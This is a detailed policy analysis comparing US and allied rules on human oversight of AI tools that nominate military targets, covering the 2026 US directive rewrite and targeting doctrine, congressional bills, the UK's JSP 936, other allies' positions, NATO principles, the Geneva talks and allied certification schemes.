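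The memorandum gives little idea of what the new version will contain. The update is supposed to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, which could mean tighter or looser rules. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) puts more weight on speed, describing the aim as accelerating adoption while keeping systems "robust, steerable, controllable" and preserving clear lines of accountability. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell thought the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. It also noted that the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A supplier's own restrictions are therefore unlikely to make up for a weak directive.

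Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions and sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap. A better definition would change little for targeting tools, though. Whether the new directive covers software that only advises matters more.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The directive governs how the Pentagon designs and approves weapons, while joint targeting doctrine describes how American forces choose what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new edition of the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new edition is unclassified, but the latest edition available to the public dates from 2018. Outsiders know about the new one from a Bloomberg report, which The Straits Times carried and NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

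The doctrine's new chapter on the future of targeting envisions AI initiating actions while humans monitor it. Humans initiate actions in current practice, but the chapter suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI may require American forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems". In the launcher case, the software might then task a drone, match a weapon to the target and prepare the strike by itself. An officer would watch and could object, but failing to object is much easier than approving a strike.

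The rest of the document is more cautious. It warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on the history of automation in targeting states that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and for complying with the law of war, whatever tool they use. The edition also adds material on reducing civilian harm. It came out shortly after the Pentagon announced an investigation into the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

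Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, made a similar promise the same day, when he announced a network of AI agents for targeting and battle management. These assurances describe present practice, so they do not contradict the new chapter, which describes a possible future. The official did not explain which decisions are critical. Ranking a farm machine first on a list of launchers may not count, even if the ranking largely determines what the commander approves.

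The doctrine also proposes using AI to corroborate target data by comparing it across several platforms. If the satellite model labels the object a launcher and a model analyzing drone video labels it a combine harvester, the software can alert somebody to the possible mistake. But if both models were trained on the same flawed photographs, they may make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other. Some members of Congress want corroboration that does not come only from AI.

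### What the bills would make a person do

The main vehicle for any new rules is the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defence policy bill. The House passed its version 216–212 in July, according to Carter's *Mike Rogers backs House NDAA as Ndaa passes 216-212* (2026). A vote to begin debate on the Senate's version failed 50–46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

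The two chambers were still negotiating a final text in early December. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step on a shell bill that may carry both the defence act and government funding (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*, 2026). Thune expected a text that weekend and votes the following week, before funding ran out on 11 December. A dispute over money for the Iran war, not AI, was holding up the defence act. Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026) also reported that the act might be combined with the funding bill. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats will control (The Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026).

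The proposals differ in what they would ask of a person and in whether they cover tools that only advise.

| Proposal | What a person would have to do | Does it cover advisory tools? |
|---|---|---|
| Senate defence bill | Supervise the system and be able to intervene or stop it, with records of how it selected targets | Probably, at least in part |
| House defence bill, section 1513 | Nothing directly, because the Pentagon would write the rules | Yes, expressly |
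| Schiff bill | A named commander exercises final judgment and answers for each engagement or class of engagements | Apparently only as part of a weapon system |
| Beyer–Barrett–Jacobs bill | Oversee or approve lethal use and, for five years, confirm each target from a second source | Probably, but the wording leaves room for dispute |
| Gillibrand bill | Choose targets for nuclear weapons without AI | Yes, for nuclear weapons only |

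The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill on 10 June. The draft keeps the directive's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment and adds requirements. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to let human operators supervise them, intervene or terminate, and take manual control if something fails. They would also have to give operators adequate monitoring data and keep records of target selection data and logic. The draft would write the directive's reviews into law, create a repository for failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

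A tester can check most of these features. For the launcher, the tester could check whether the tool stored the satellite image, the label and the reason for the ranking, and whether an officer could stop the strike after approving it. Deciding how much supervision each tool needs is harder. The committee's text largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would sort autonomous weapons and AI capabilities by the human judgment they need. Level 1 would cover weapons that pose little or no risk to life if they fail, and Level 2 those that pose moderate or high risk.

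For an advisory tool this is nearly circular, because the classification would depend on the human behaviour it is supposed to determine. If officers check every nomination carefully, a wrong label is unlikely to kill anyone and the tool looks like Level 1. If they approve everything, it is clearly Level 2. Certifiers could avoid the circularity by assuming that the human check fails, but the bill would have to require that assumption.

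Qualifying words could also weaken the duties. S. 4682, a Senate bill, similarly requires supervision, intervention and manual control, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". It requires supervision and intervention only when appropriate given the system's design, so a developer could argue that a fast system is not designed for anyone to interrupt.

The committee also adopted substantial portions of the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. One provision would require the Pentagon's chief operational tester to publish standards for testing AI components in autonomous weapons, including how well people and machines perform as a team. Published standards would be more useful to a foreign certifier than another general promise of human responsibility. But the provision covers only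 autonomous weapons, and the tester's office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's May text of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon a year to update Directive 3000.09 and related policies. The updated policies would have to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". The section's examples include target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendation, so it would clearly cover Maven's targeting functions.

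Section 1513 would require the Pentagon to set requirements for approval, human intervention, record-keeping, testing and training, but would let it decide what they say, which is the section's weakness. The Pentagon could decide that looking at a summary screen was enough. The committee wanted the rules on intervention to be "realistic and combat-effective". Its summary of the section mentions rapid revalidation of systems, but the corresponding item in the text concerns procedures for "rapidly fielding" capabilities after material changes to software, models or data. A commander would want to know whether the department had revalidated a changed system or just fielded it quickly. The section would at least require the secretary to report to the defence committees twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems and uses the department had approved, restricted or suspended.

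**The Schiff bill.** Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, introduced on 8 June, covers the human role in more detail. It would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to choosing the target. The software would have to show operators the quality and completeness of its input data in real time or nearly so, and keep records of target selection, decision logic and operators' actions. Testers could, but would not have to, examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation. If the secretary could not attest that an existing system complied, forces would have to stop using it immediately.

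The commander is defined as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon system. This may cause problems because, read literally, it could mean a four-star general, who would be accountable for the launcher strike but could not study the image. Accountability at that level might encourage better procedures, but it would not add another person to examine the farmhouse.

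Schiff's bill also covers less than its language suggests. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to generate, prioritise or recommend targets, which sounds like a description of Maven. But its main requirements, like the directive, exclude systems that are not weapon systems. They also exclude systems whose only purpose and outcome is to identify potential targets without further human involvement, though the testing requirements would still apply to those. A tool that only detects launchers would therefore be exempt from the duty to name a commander and keep records. A platform that also ranked targets and sent them to an aircraft would be much harder to exclude.

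Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June includes a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which the Senate committee did not adopt. The committee's own prohibition covers only the decision to launch or detonate, so AI could still help draw up the list of targets from which a president chooses. Gillibrand's ban rests on the view that AI advice on targets is dangerous in itself, a position that none of the other proposals takes so clearly.

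### Does the second-source bill reach advisory tools?

The closest American counterpart to B's rule is the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, a House bill by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett. For five years after enactment, it would require a commander or operator to verify any target using "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence".

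The bill would apply whenever American forces use force "involving" an autonomous weapon system or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system". It defines the first term but not the second. There is a good argument that the second includes advisory tools. The operative sentence refers to systems, not weapons, and the bill's definition of artificial intelligence, taken from an existing statute, expressly includes machines that make recommendations. If Maven nominated the launcher and an aircraft then destroyed it, the strike surely involved Maven. The second-source rule would also be of limited use if it did not cover software that proposes targets.

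A Pentagon lawyer could find some support for a narrower reading. The bill's headings refer to AI-enabled *weapon* systems, as does the summary in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*. The bill also refers to a target "of such system", which fits a missile better than a database. American courts use headings to resolve ambiguity but do not normally let them override clear text, so the bill probably covers advisory tools when an attack follows from their output. But the Pentagon would interpret the bill first, because it would write the procedures, and a court might never hear a challenge. The sponsors could resolve the ambiguity by using the list of functions in section 1513.

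The bill is less clear about what would count as a second source. An officer who opens the original satellite photograph is looking at data generated by a camera, not an AI. That might satisfy the bill, even though the software misread the same photograph. If "secondary" means a separate source, the officer would need something like B's drone. The words "not exclusively" allow other shortcuts, such as adding an analyst's sentence to a machine-written report. A certifier would need to know which of these the Pentagon accepted before treating the American check as equivalent to B's.

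The bill's permanent requirement is looser than its publicity suggests. The Pentagon would have to ensure "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal uses. Because of the "or", oversight alone could be enough, and an officer monitoring actions that AI has initiated might count as oversight. The bill might therefore permit much of what the April doctrine envisages after five years.

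The exemption for missile defence has two parts. The first covers any United States missile defence system. The second covers other defences designed to intercept missiles, munitions or other weapons that an enemy uses against the United States or its armed forces, but it does not mention allies. A Patriot battery defending Warsaw would be exempt under the first part, but an American gun that shoots down drones might not be exempt if it were protecting only Polish troops. The exemption would also not cover an air strike on an enemy rocket launcher, even one about to fire on a town, because the aircraft would be attacking the launcher rather than intercepting its rockets.

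### Policy or statute?

The best example for those who prefer flexible policy is the launcher about to fire. The Beyer bill has no exception for cases in which a second source is unavailable, while the law of war requires only what is feasible. Under the bill, a commander whose nearest drone is forty minutes away might have to let the launcher fire. The doctrine expresses concern about this kind of delay and about adversaries who may not accept it. Defenders of the Pentagon's approach can add that commanders are already responsible for complying with the law of war and that the directive already requires human judgment. They can also point out that the technology changes quickly, so a rule that distrusts AI confirmation may make sense in 2026 but prevent a better check in 2029. According to The Straits Times, several targeting experts hope that more AI would reduce mistakes, for example by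 automatically comparing a proposed target with Google Maps and flagging anything odd for a person to examine.

Not all supporters of a statute want to slow the military down. Jacobs described the House bill as a way to help the armed forces keep pace with new technology while upholding humanitarian law. Barrett wanted safeguards now so that forces use AI ethically and transparently, and Beyer argued that no machine should be allowed to decide by itself to kill a person. A statute would prevent a defence secretary from removing the requirement for human oversight. Events in 2026 support their concern about relying on policy. The Pentagon changed its targeting doctrine without telling the public, and the president ordered a rewrite of the main directive within 90 days, but the deadline passed with no published result.

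Putting the requirements in a statute would do more to make them stable than to make them strict. A vague law can be as permissive as a vague directive, and much in the Beyer bill depends on one "or". But allies could read a statute, and they would know that only another act of Congress could change it. They can currently read the 2023 directive but not the doctrine that American officers use to pick targets.

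The bill's sponsors could meet much of the objection about speed by requiring a second source unless waiting for one would be impracticable, and by making the commander record the reason for proceeding without one. The commander could then strike a launcher that was about to fire, but would have to explain not waiting for the drone if the launcher's crew was asleep. The bill would already require the Pentagon to report to Congress, within a year of enactment, on how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force.

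## How do other allies' requirements differ?

The United Kingdom has published a directive that clearly covers AI targeting tools, which the American directive on autonomous weapons mostly does not. France, Germany and the Netherlands have said more in public about autonomous weapons than about software that advises. Australia treats human control as the sum of many checks over a weapon's life. None of the five appears to have a statute that specifies what a person must check before approving an AI tool's target nomination. The European Union's AI Act does not set such a requirement for its members either, because it excludes systems used only for military purposes.

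All five have ratified Additional Protocol I, so their commanders must verify targets regardless of their AI policies. The policies differ mainly in the stage at which they place human oversight. Some focus on the design of a system and others on the decision to use it, while very little of the public material covers individual strikes.

### The United Kingdom

The main British rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), an internal directive usually called JSP 936. It applies to software that recognises objects in surveillance imagery and to AI in decision-support tools, so it would cover the tool that found the launcher. The directive marks compulsory steps with "must" and recommended ones with "should".

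Several of the compulsory steps would help a certifier. For every agreed context of use, the team responsible for a system must set out where humans are involved and who is ultimately accountable. If forces use the system for something else, the team must examine both points again, which should catch drift like Maven's move from analysing video to targeting. Staff must label any product that AI helped to make, so an officer reading the summary of the launcher would know that AI had worked on it. Staff must also define the conditions in which the AI performs acceptably, monitor it in use and withdraw it if it behaves outside acceptable bounds.

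The provisions closest to B's second-source rule are only recommendations. When AI advises an operator, staff should identify alternate sources of information and their origins. When it supports important or risky decisions, a subject expert should make additional checks on its output. The stated purpose of the first recommendation is to understand how much the AI influences the operator, so a team could follow it by noting that a drone feed exists, without anyone looking at the feed. An expert could follow the second by studying the same satellite image the software misread.

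An older British document, the Ministry of Defence's 2004 manual on the law of armed conflict, deals more directly with the commander's task. It lists what commanders should consider when deciding whether something is a military objective, including whether they can personally verify the target, what intelligence reports and reconnaissance pictures show, and how much risk verification would create for their own forces. The manual predates today's targeting software, but none of these considerations depends on whether an analyst or a machine proposed the target. The manual also leaves the commander free to decide that a drone is too far away to verify the target.

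JSP 936 also determines who approves an AI project. Teams rate its ethical risk by likelihood and impact. Projects rated "critical" or "severe" go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers, while those rated "moderate" can be approved within the command or organisation concerned. AI in weapons and other "kinetic effects" gets special attention. But the rating should reflect the risk that remains once safeguards are in place and working as intended. If the main safeguard is an officer who checks every nomination, a targeting tool could get a lower rating and a more junior approver on the assumption that the officer really checks. The American bill that would sort AI by how much harm its failure could cause has a similar flaw.

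British and American requirements could also differ on explanations. The ministry accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual output of a machine-learning system, and it relies on testing to show how well the system performs overall. The US Senate's draft defence bill would require records of the data and logic behind target selection. A tool could therefore satisfy the British directive, JSP 936, and fail the American requirement, if Congress enacts it. JSP 936 requires data provenance records and auditable evidence for an annual statement of ethical assurance, but it does not require staff to record who approved each nomination and on what basis.

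The directive is unusually specific about allied software. Before British forces use AI developed abroad, a senior officer responsible for AI ethics must be satisfied that it meets British policy, and there must be a statement of ethical assurance. When Britain shares its own AI with an ally, the officer should be satisfied, as far as possible, that the ally would use it in line with British policy. An American certificate for Maven could supply much of the evidence for the officer's decision on foreign AI, but the officer would still have to make that decision, and the ministry would still apply its own legal and ethical framework wherever its forces used the tool.

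Allies can rely on JSP 936 only to a limited extent. It is policy, so the ministry can change it without Parliament. Its cover note describes it as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it after assessing the risk. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of implementing its requirements. The ministry also declines to list which systems comply, because it says compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. An ally would therefore have to ask whether a particular British tool meets the directive.

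### Did Britain stop requiring humans to choose targets?

In late May 2026, British ministers were re-examining the principle that humans should always choose the targets of lethal weapons, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must be a human in the loop but forces must also be able to take the human out when required, and insisted that this was consistent with government policy. A short summary in Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described officials as considering whether to lift "requirements that humans should always choose targets".

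The 2022 British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets", which is not quite that requirement. A soldier who launches a missile at an area full of enemy tanks is involved, even if the missile picks the tank. Carns pointed out that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. His claim of consistency is therefore plausible, at least for weapons that a person launches within known limits.

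Making human involvement optional would be a real change in UK policy. The United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2024), as quoted by the Financial Times, rules out weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement. The government does not appear to have abandoned that position. After the Geneva conference in November 2026, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that there must be human involvement in the use of weapons that detect, select and engage targets, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. But the government began reviewing its rules on uncrewed and autonomous systems in February, and the review could still change the wording.

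The argument was about weapons, but the British Army is also buying software that advises. *Killing By Code*, a briefing by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, reports that twenty-six companies have won contracts under a scheme for AI that supports the "Decide" part of acquiring targets. JSP 936 covers such software, but it isn't clear that the 2022 wording about weapons does. Drone Wars UK calls that wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The criticism is fair if the wording is read alone, but less so given that JSP 936 requires a team to write down what human involvement it considers appropriate.

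### France

France lets a commander assign some tasks to a weapon, but the commander remains responsible for them. The clearest account is a 2021 opinion by the defence ministry's ethics committee, which advises the minister. The committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones. Commanders may assign these weapons tasks such as identifying, classifying and engaging targets, but only after assessing the situation and within limits of time, space and circumstance. Commanders therefore exercise their judgment mainly before the weapon goes into action and need not approve each target.

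That opinion is about weapons and is only advice. The ministry's 2019 strategy for AI in defence is broader, and its priorities include decision support for planning and conducting operations. It commits France to respect for international law, sufficient human control and the permanent responsibility of commanders. These are policy commitments, and an officer looking at the launcher on the screen could not tell from them whether "sufficient" control requires opening the satellite image.

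On this basis, a French certifier could reasonably ask an ally for the software's operating limits and a clear chain of command above it, but meeting these requests would not necessarily lead to a second check of the farmhouse.

### Germany

Germany says publicly that it wants to ban weapons wholly beyond human control and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. Its Foreign Office told heise online, for a report on the Geneva talks titled *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, that human control is imperative in both the development and the use of weapons with autonomous functions. Germany promotes this two-tier approach with France. In 2022 the two governments and those of the Netherlands, Finland, Norway, Spain and Sweden set it out in a joint paper for the United Nations talks.

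Germany's two-tier diplomatic position concerns weapons and does not directly cover advisory tools. The first tier would ban weapons that are beyond human control. A tool whose recommendations a human approves is plainly not beyond human control in this sense, so the first tier excludes almost nothing that allies would want to certify. The second tier matters more, but it still needs rules on what control requires.

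German military guidance on the law of war is older and more concrete. The 1992 manual required every responsible military leader to verify the military nature of a target before engaging it. A new edition replaced that manual in 2013, but the underlying treaty duty has not changed and also applies to targets nominated by software. The 1992 manual does not explain how far a leader could rely on a machine to verify a target, since there was no reason to address this at the time.

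### The Netherlands

The Dutch government bases its policy on "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners against autonomous weapons also use. Two of its advisory bodies explained the idea in a 2015 report, whose advice the government largely accepted. The report defined an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person decides to deploy it, selects and engages targets matching criteria people set in advance, and that nobody can stop once the attack has begun. It still concluded that humans could keep meaningful control over such a weapon.

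They could do so, in the advisers' view, because people control an attack through a "wider loop" of decisions, even if no one can interrupt it once it is under way. People set the military goal, choose the type of target and the weapon, estimate civilian harm, and decide when and where to use the weapon.

The Dutch argument depends on people doing the work in the wider loop, or at least understanding it well enough to make a conscious choice. AI targeting tools complicate this argument because they can do much of that work. A Dutch certifier should therefore pay close attention to how staff use advisory software, even though the 2015 report was about weapons and the government's position is policy rather than statute.

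### Australia

Australia treats human control as a series of stages rather than a single moment. In a 2019 paper for the United Nations talks, it described a "system of control" that runs from the legal framework and weapon design through testing, legal review, training, rules of engagement and the targeting process to evaluation after an attack. Each stage restricts what can happen in the next. The paper was a diplomatic explanation of how Australia controls weapons and created no new duties.

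This approach makes mutual recognition easier because an ally can supply evidence for some stages while Australia handles the others. An American test report could count towards the testing stage without any claim that American officers check targets as Australians do. However, a strong record at six stages can make a poor check at the seventh look less important than it is. For example, extensive testing of the image model would not help the people in the farmhouse if everyone assumed that someone else had checked for them.

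A second Australian document, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, covers advisory software more directly. This 2021 report from the defence department's science and technology group organises its questions under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. The traceability questions include how forces record the actions of an AI system, which most of the diplomatic papers do not address. But the report offers a method for project teams and does not state official policy. Newer internal rules may well go further.

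### The requirements compared

The table covers rules and positions that bear on AI, plus the German manual. A dash means the documents described above do not settle the point. Armed forces keep most of their rules of engagement and targeting directives secret, so a dash is not evidence that a state has no rule.

| State | Human approval | Second-source check | Named responsible commander | Ability to intervene | Records kept | Legal force |
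|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels" of human judgment over weapons. Operators select targets for semi-autonomous ones | None in the directive. A House bill would require one for five years | None for each strike in the directive. The Schiff bill would add one | Operators can switch off weapon functions. Advisory tools are mostly outside the directive | Only pending bills would require records of target selection | Department policy |
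| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate" involvement | Recommends identifying alternate sources and an expert check on risky decisions | An accountable person for each context of use | Forces must withdraw a system that behaves unacceptably | Data provenance and assurance evidence. No rule on individual nominations | Department policy, partly compulsory |
| France | Commanders assess the situation and set limits for partly autonomous weapons | – | Commanders remain responsible | – | – | Ministry strategy and ethics advice |
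| Germany | Human control over weapons with autonomous functions | – | The responsible leader verifies the target | – | – | Diplomatic position and military manual |
| Netherlands | People choose the type of target and decide to deploy the weapon | – | – | Not essential after launch | – | Government policy |
| Australia | Control at many stages, including targeting | – | – | – | Guidance asks how forces record what an AI system does | Diplomatic paper and research guidance |

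The second-source column contains the least information. If any of these allies has B's rule, it is probably in a classified targeting directive. A foreign certifier could not check a tool against that directive unless B shared it.

### What "human control" can mean

British ministers have treated their own phrase for human oversight and the campaigners' phrase as nearly interchangeable. In a 2024 House of Lords debate, reported in Computer Weekly's *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons*, the defence minister Lord Minto promised "context-appropriate human involvement and, therefore, meaningful human control". Under this wording, control is meaningful by definition once the ministry has decided that the level of involvement suits the context, so an ally who thinks the involvement was too slight has nothing further to test.

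The officer might approve the launcher nomination after five seconds, using a tool that headquarters has already restricted to vehicles in a certain district and that engineers have tested there. A Dutch official could point to the decisions in the wider loop as control, a French official could point to the limits that the command set in advance, and a German official could say that the system was never beyond human control. An Australian official would ask about the earlier stages, while a British team would check what it had written down for this context of use. American policy sets no minimum time for approval. All six might accept the statement that a human controlled the strike, but B would still refuse to fly the mission because nobody had confirmed the target from a second source.

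The differences in wording reflect a dispute over whether a person must judge each target or a reliable process is enough. Relying on a process is easier to defend for a missile used in an empty desert, where it can find only tanks, than for software that ranks vehicles beside farmhouses, where the relevant facts change from hour to hour.

Allies can avoid some of the confusion by describing specific acts instead of using phrases such as "under meaningful human control", which they interpret differently and auditors cannot check. For example, "An officer opened the original image and compared it with the label" means much the same in London and The Hague, and an auditor can check whether it happened.

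### NATO's principles and the political declaration

NATO defence ministers agreed six Principles of Responsible Use in October 2021, as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to AI in defence generally, including advisory tools. Every NATO member has accepted them, but they are political commitments and do not bind states as a treaty would.

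Two of NATO's AI principles, reliability and governability, come close to something a certifier could test. Under reliability, an application should have explicit, well-defined uses, and its developers or users should test it for those uses throughout its life, including through NATO or national certification. Under governability, people should be able to detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. But switching off the software that nominated a target would not recall an aircraft that already had the coordinates, so a tool could satisfy the governability principle without giving anyone a way to stop the strike. NATO is also developing a certification standard based on responsible AI.

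NATO's responsibility principle calls for clear human responsibility and appropriate judgment and care, but it does not specify whether the responsible person is the analyst, the commander or the official who bought the software. JSP 936 describes British principles as closely aligned with NATO's. The two texts are compatible at that level of generality, but JSP 936 adds named roles and compulsory steps that other allies are free to leave out.

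The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy has wider backing. The United States launched it in The Hague in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including all six in the table, so it covers Australia as well as the NATO members. It is not legally binding either. Its description of military AI expressly includes decision-support systems, so it is more useful here than most of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons.

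Under the declaration, states should conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences, and use methods and data sources that others can audit. They should also train people who use or approve AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. An ally could fairly cite the training commitment to ask for a syllabus, but it could not demand a second source, a minimum review time or the name of the commander who approved a strike, because the declaration requires none of these.

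### The November 2026 decision in Geneva

Talks in Geneva may eventually produce more detailed rules on human control of autonomous weapons. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's expert group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide its legal status, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

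The treaty's review conference ran from 16 to 21 November. Its chair, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, had proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol, while the United States wanted five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument. According to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that collates press reports, some countries rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years.

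The choice of verb leaves open the legal status of the text, which the expert group will develop. The group will also recommend that status, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee vote in October. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can still block the outcome in 2028. The decision does not yet give commanders any new duties.

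Even a binding protocol would probably not cover the launcher tool. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that predates the expert group's final report, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A targeting tool connected to an aircraft could be one of those components, but if a commander has to approve the launcher as a target before the aircraft attacks, a human has intervened. According to heise online, critics of the September text complained that it does not deal with AI-assisted target selection such as Israel has used in Gaza.

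The same critics object that the text lacks provisions on traceability, predictability and reliability. Some participants had already asked to restore agreed language on all three, according to the *CCW Report* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Even if those provisions formally applied only to autonomous weapons, they would have been useful to certifiers, because allies could have borrowed the wording for advisory tools. The delegates' preferred phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combines Britain's "context-appropriate", America's "judgement" and the campaigners' "control". It may help them reach consensus, but it has the same problem as the terms it combines.

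Press accounts conflict over whether France and Germany supported binding rules. *Banner and Backbone* notes that *The Guardian* listed both among the countries that resisted a binding law, along with the United Kingdom, Turkey, Japan and South Korea, while NPR counted both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules.

Germany's Foreign Office told heise online that it was ready to join negotiations on a binding protocol that could win consensus, but did not rule out supporting a different mandate. It considered the end-of-2028 deadline important. Germany thus favoured binding rules but was willing to accept less, which may explain why it is on both lists. NPR's description is closer to Germany's stated preference.

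The evidence on France is less direct. According to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the British campaign group Article 36, France had earlier joined Germany and 40 other states in a statement that the draft rules were ready for negotiation. Germany also names France as a partner in the two-tier approach. Both facts suggest that France does not oppose a binding instrument, though neither shows what its delegates accepted in the final hours.

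*The Guardian*'s description fits the United Kingdom better. It did not join the statement by the 42 states, and Lord Minto had told the Lords in 2024 that a swift international instrument on these weapons would be "a gift to our adversaries". The government has since softened its position slightly. Pollard confirmed that Britain joined the November consensus, under which the experts must at least consider a binding protocol.

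In its working paper for the conference, the United States objected that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the countries that ratified it and those that did not. Allies are already divided this way over cluster munitions, and a protocol that Germany joined and the United States rejected would divide them over autonomous functions too. Staff in one headquarters might then have to switch off a feature for German officers and leave it on for Americans. Voluntary rules would not guarantee a common standard either, as the differences between JSP 936 and Directive 3000.09 show.

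## Which shared approval schemes exist, and how far do they reach?

Allies already accept one another's approvals of secure computer products and, to some extent, of military aircraft, even though each state has its own rules in both fields. NATO has begun two schemes, a certification standard and a badge for tested products, that could do something similar for AI. Neither appears to have approved an AI targeting tool. The older schemes have a better record, but they rely on members agreeing about what to prevent, such as a crash or a stranger reading encrypted messages. Allies have no comparable agreement about what a human must do before a strike.

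### NATO's certification standard for AI

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB) began work on a certification standard on 7 February 2023, and NATO (2023) expected the board to complete it by the end of that year. The board's national representatives and NATO experts included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethicists. The board was supposed to turn NATO's Principles of Responsible Use into specific checks, mainly on governability, traceability and reliability. Nearly three years after the deadline, NATO does not appear to have published the standard or announced its completion. An internal version may exist, but national testers cannot certify products against it without access to it.

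Even with a finished standard, assessors might learn little about how well a particular tool works. NATO planned a "process standard", which would set out how teams should develop and manage AI, not how accurate the product must be. For the software that nominated the launcher, an assessor might check that the developers recorded where their training images came from and named someone to deal with errors. The developers could pass both checks even if their model often mistook farm machinery for launchers. The advantage of a process standard is that the same text can apply to an image classifier and to a program that drafts summaries.

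The standard would also bind only part of the alliance. NATO says its own bodies will have to comply with it "once issued", while allies may choose whether to use the board's tools. The Maven Smart System at SHAPE would have to meet the standard, but the version Poland bought in November 2026 would not, unless Poland chose to apply the standard. A Polish officer could move from SHAPE to the General Staff in Warsaw and use similar software under different rules.

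In the meantime, the people who run NATO's AI projects periodically assess their own compliance with the principles. This may help them find problems, but B would have little reason to accept a self-assessment in place of its own tests. The board's remit also directs it to avoid "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". The board could still write a demanding standard, but it would have to justify any check that slows a headquarters down.

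### Voluntary cross-recognition

Allied leaders endorsed a broader plan for new technology, NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), on 25 June 2025. It aims to bring new products into service within 24 months in most cases, with no more than 12 of those months for testing and integration. To help meet these targets, allies are to speed up "cross-recognition of certification standards" on a voluntary basis.

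The plan does not define cross-recognition. An ally that recognises another's standard agrees that the test is a good one, but recognising a certificate also means accepting that a particular product passed. The plan mentions only standards, and allies promise only to "endeavour" to make progress, so no ally has to accept anything that another has certified.

The plan also proposes a partnership in which allies could buy a product that another participating ally had already selected through a competition, without holding their own. This could save months of procurement work. But an ally that bought a targeting tool this way would still need to decide whether the tool required a legal review and whether it met national rules on human oversight.

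Under the plan, allies would also accept more "acquisition and procedural risks" in return for speed. That is reasonable for a cheap surveillance drone that might fly badly, but harder to defend for software that nominates targets, because people at the sites it nominates would bear much of the risk.

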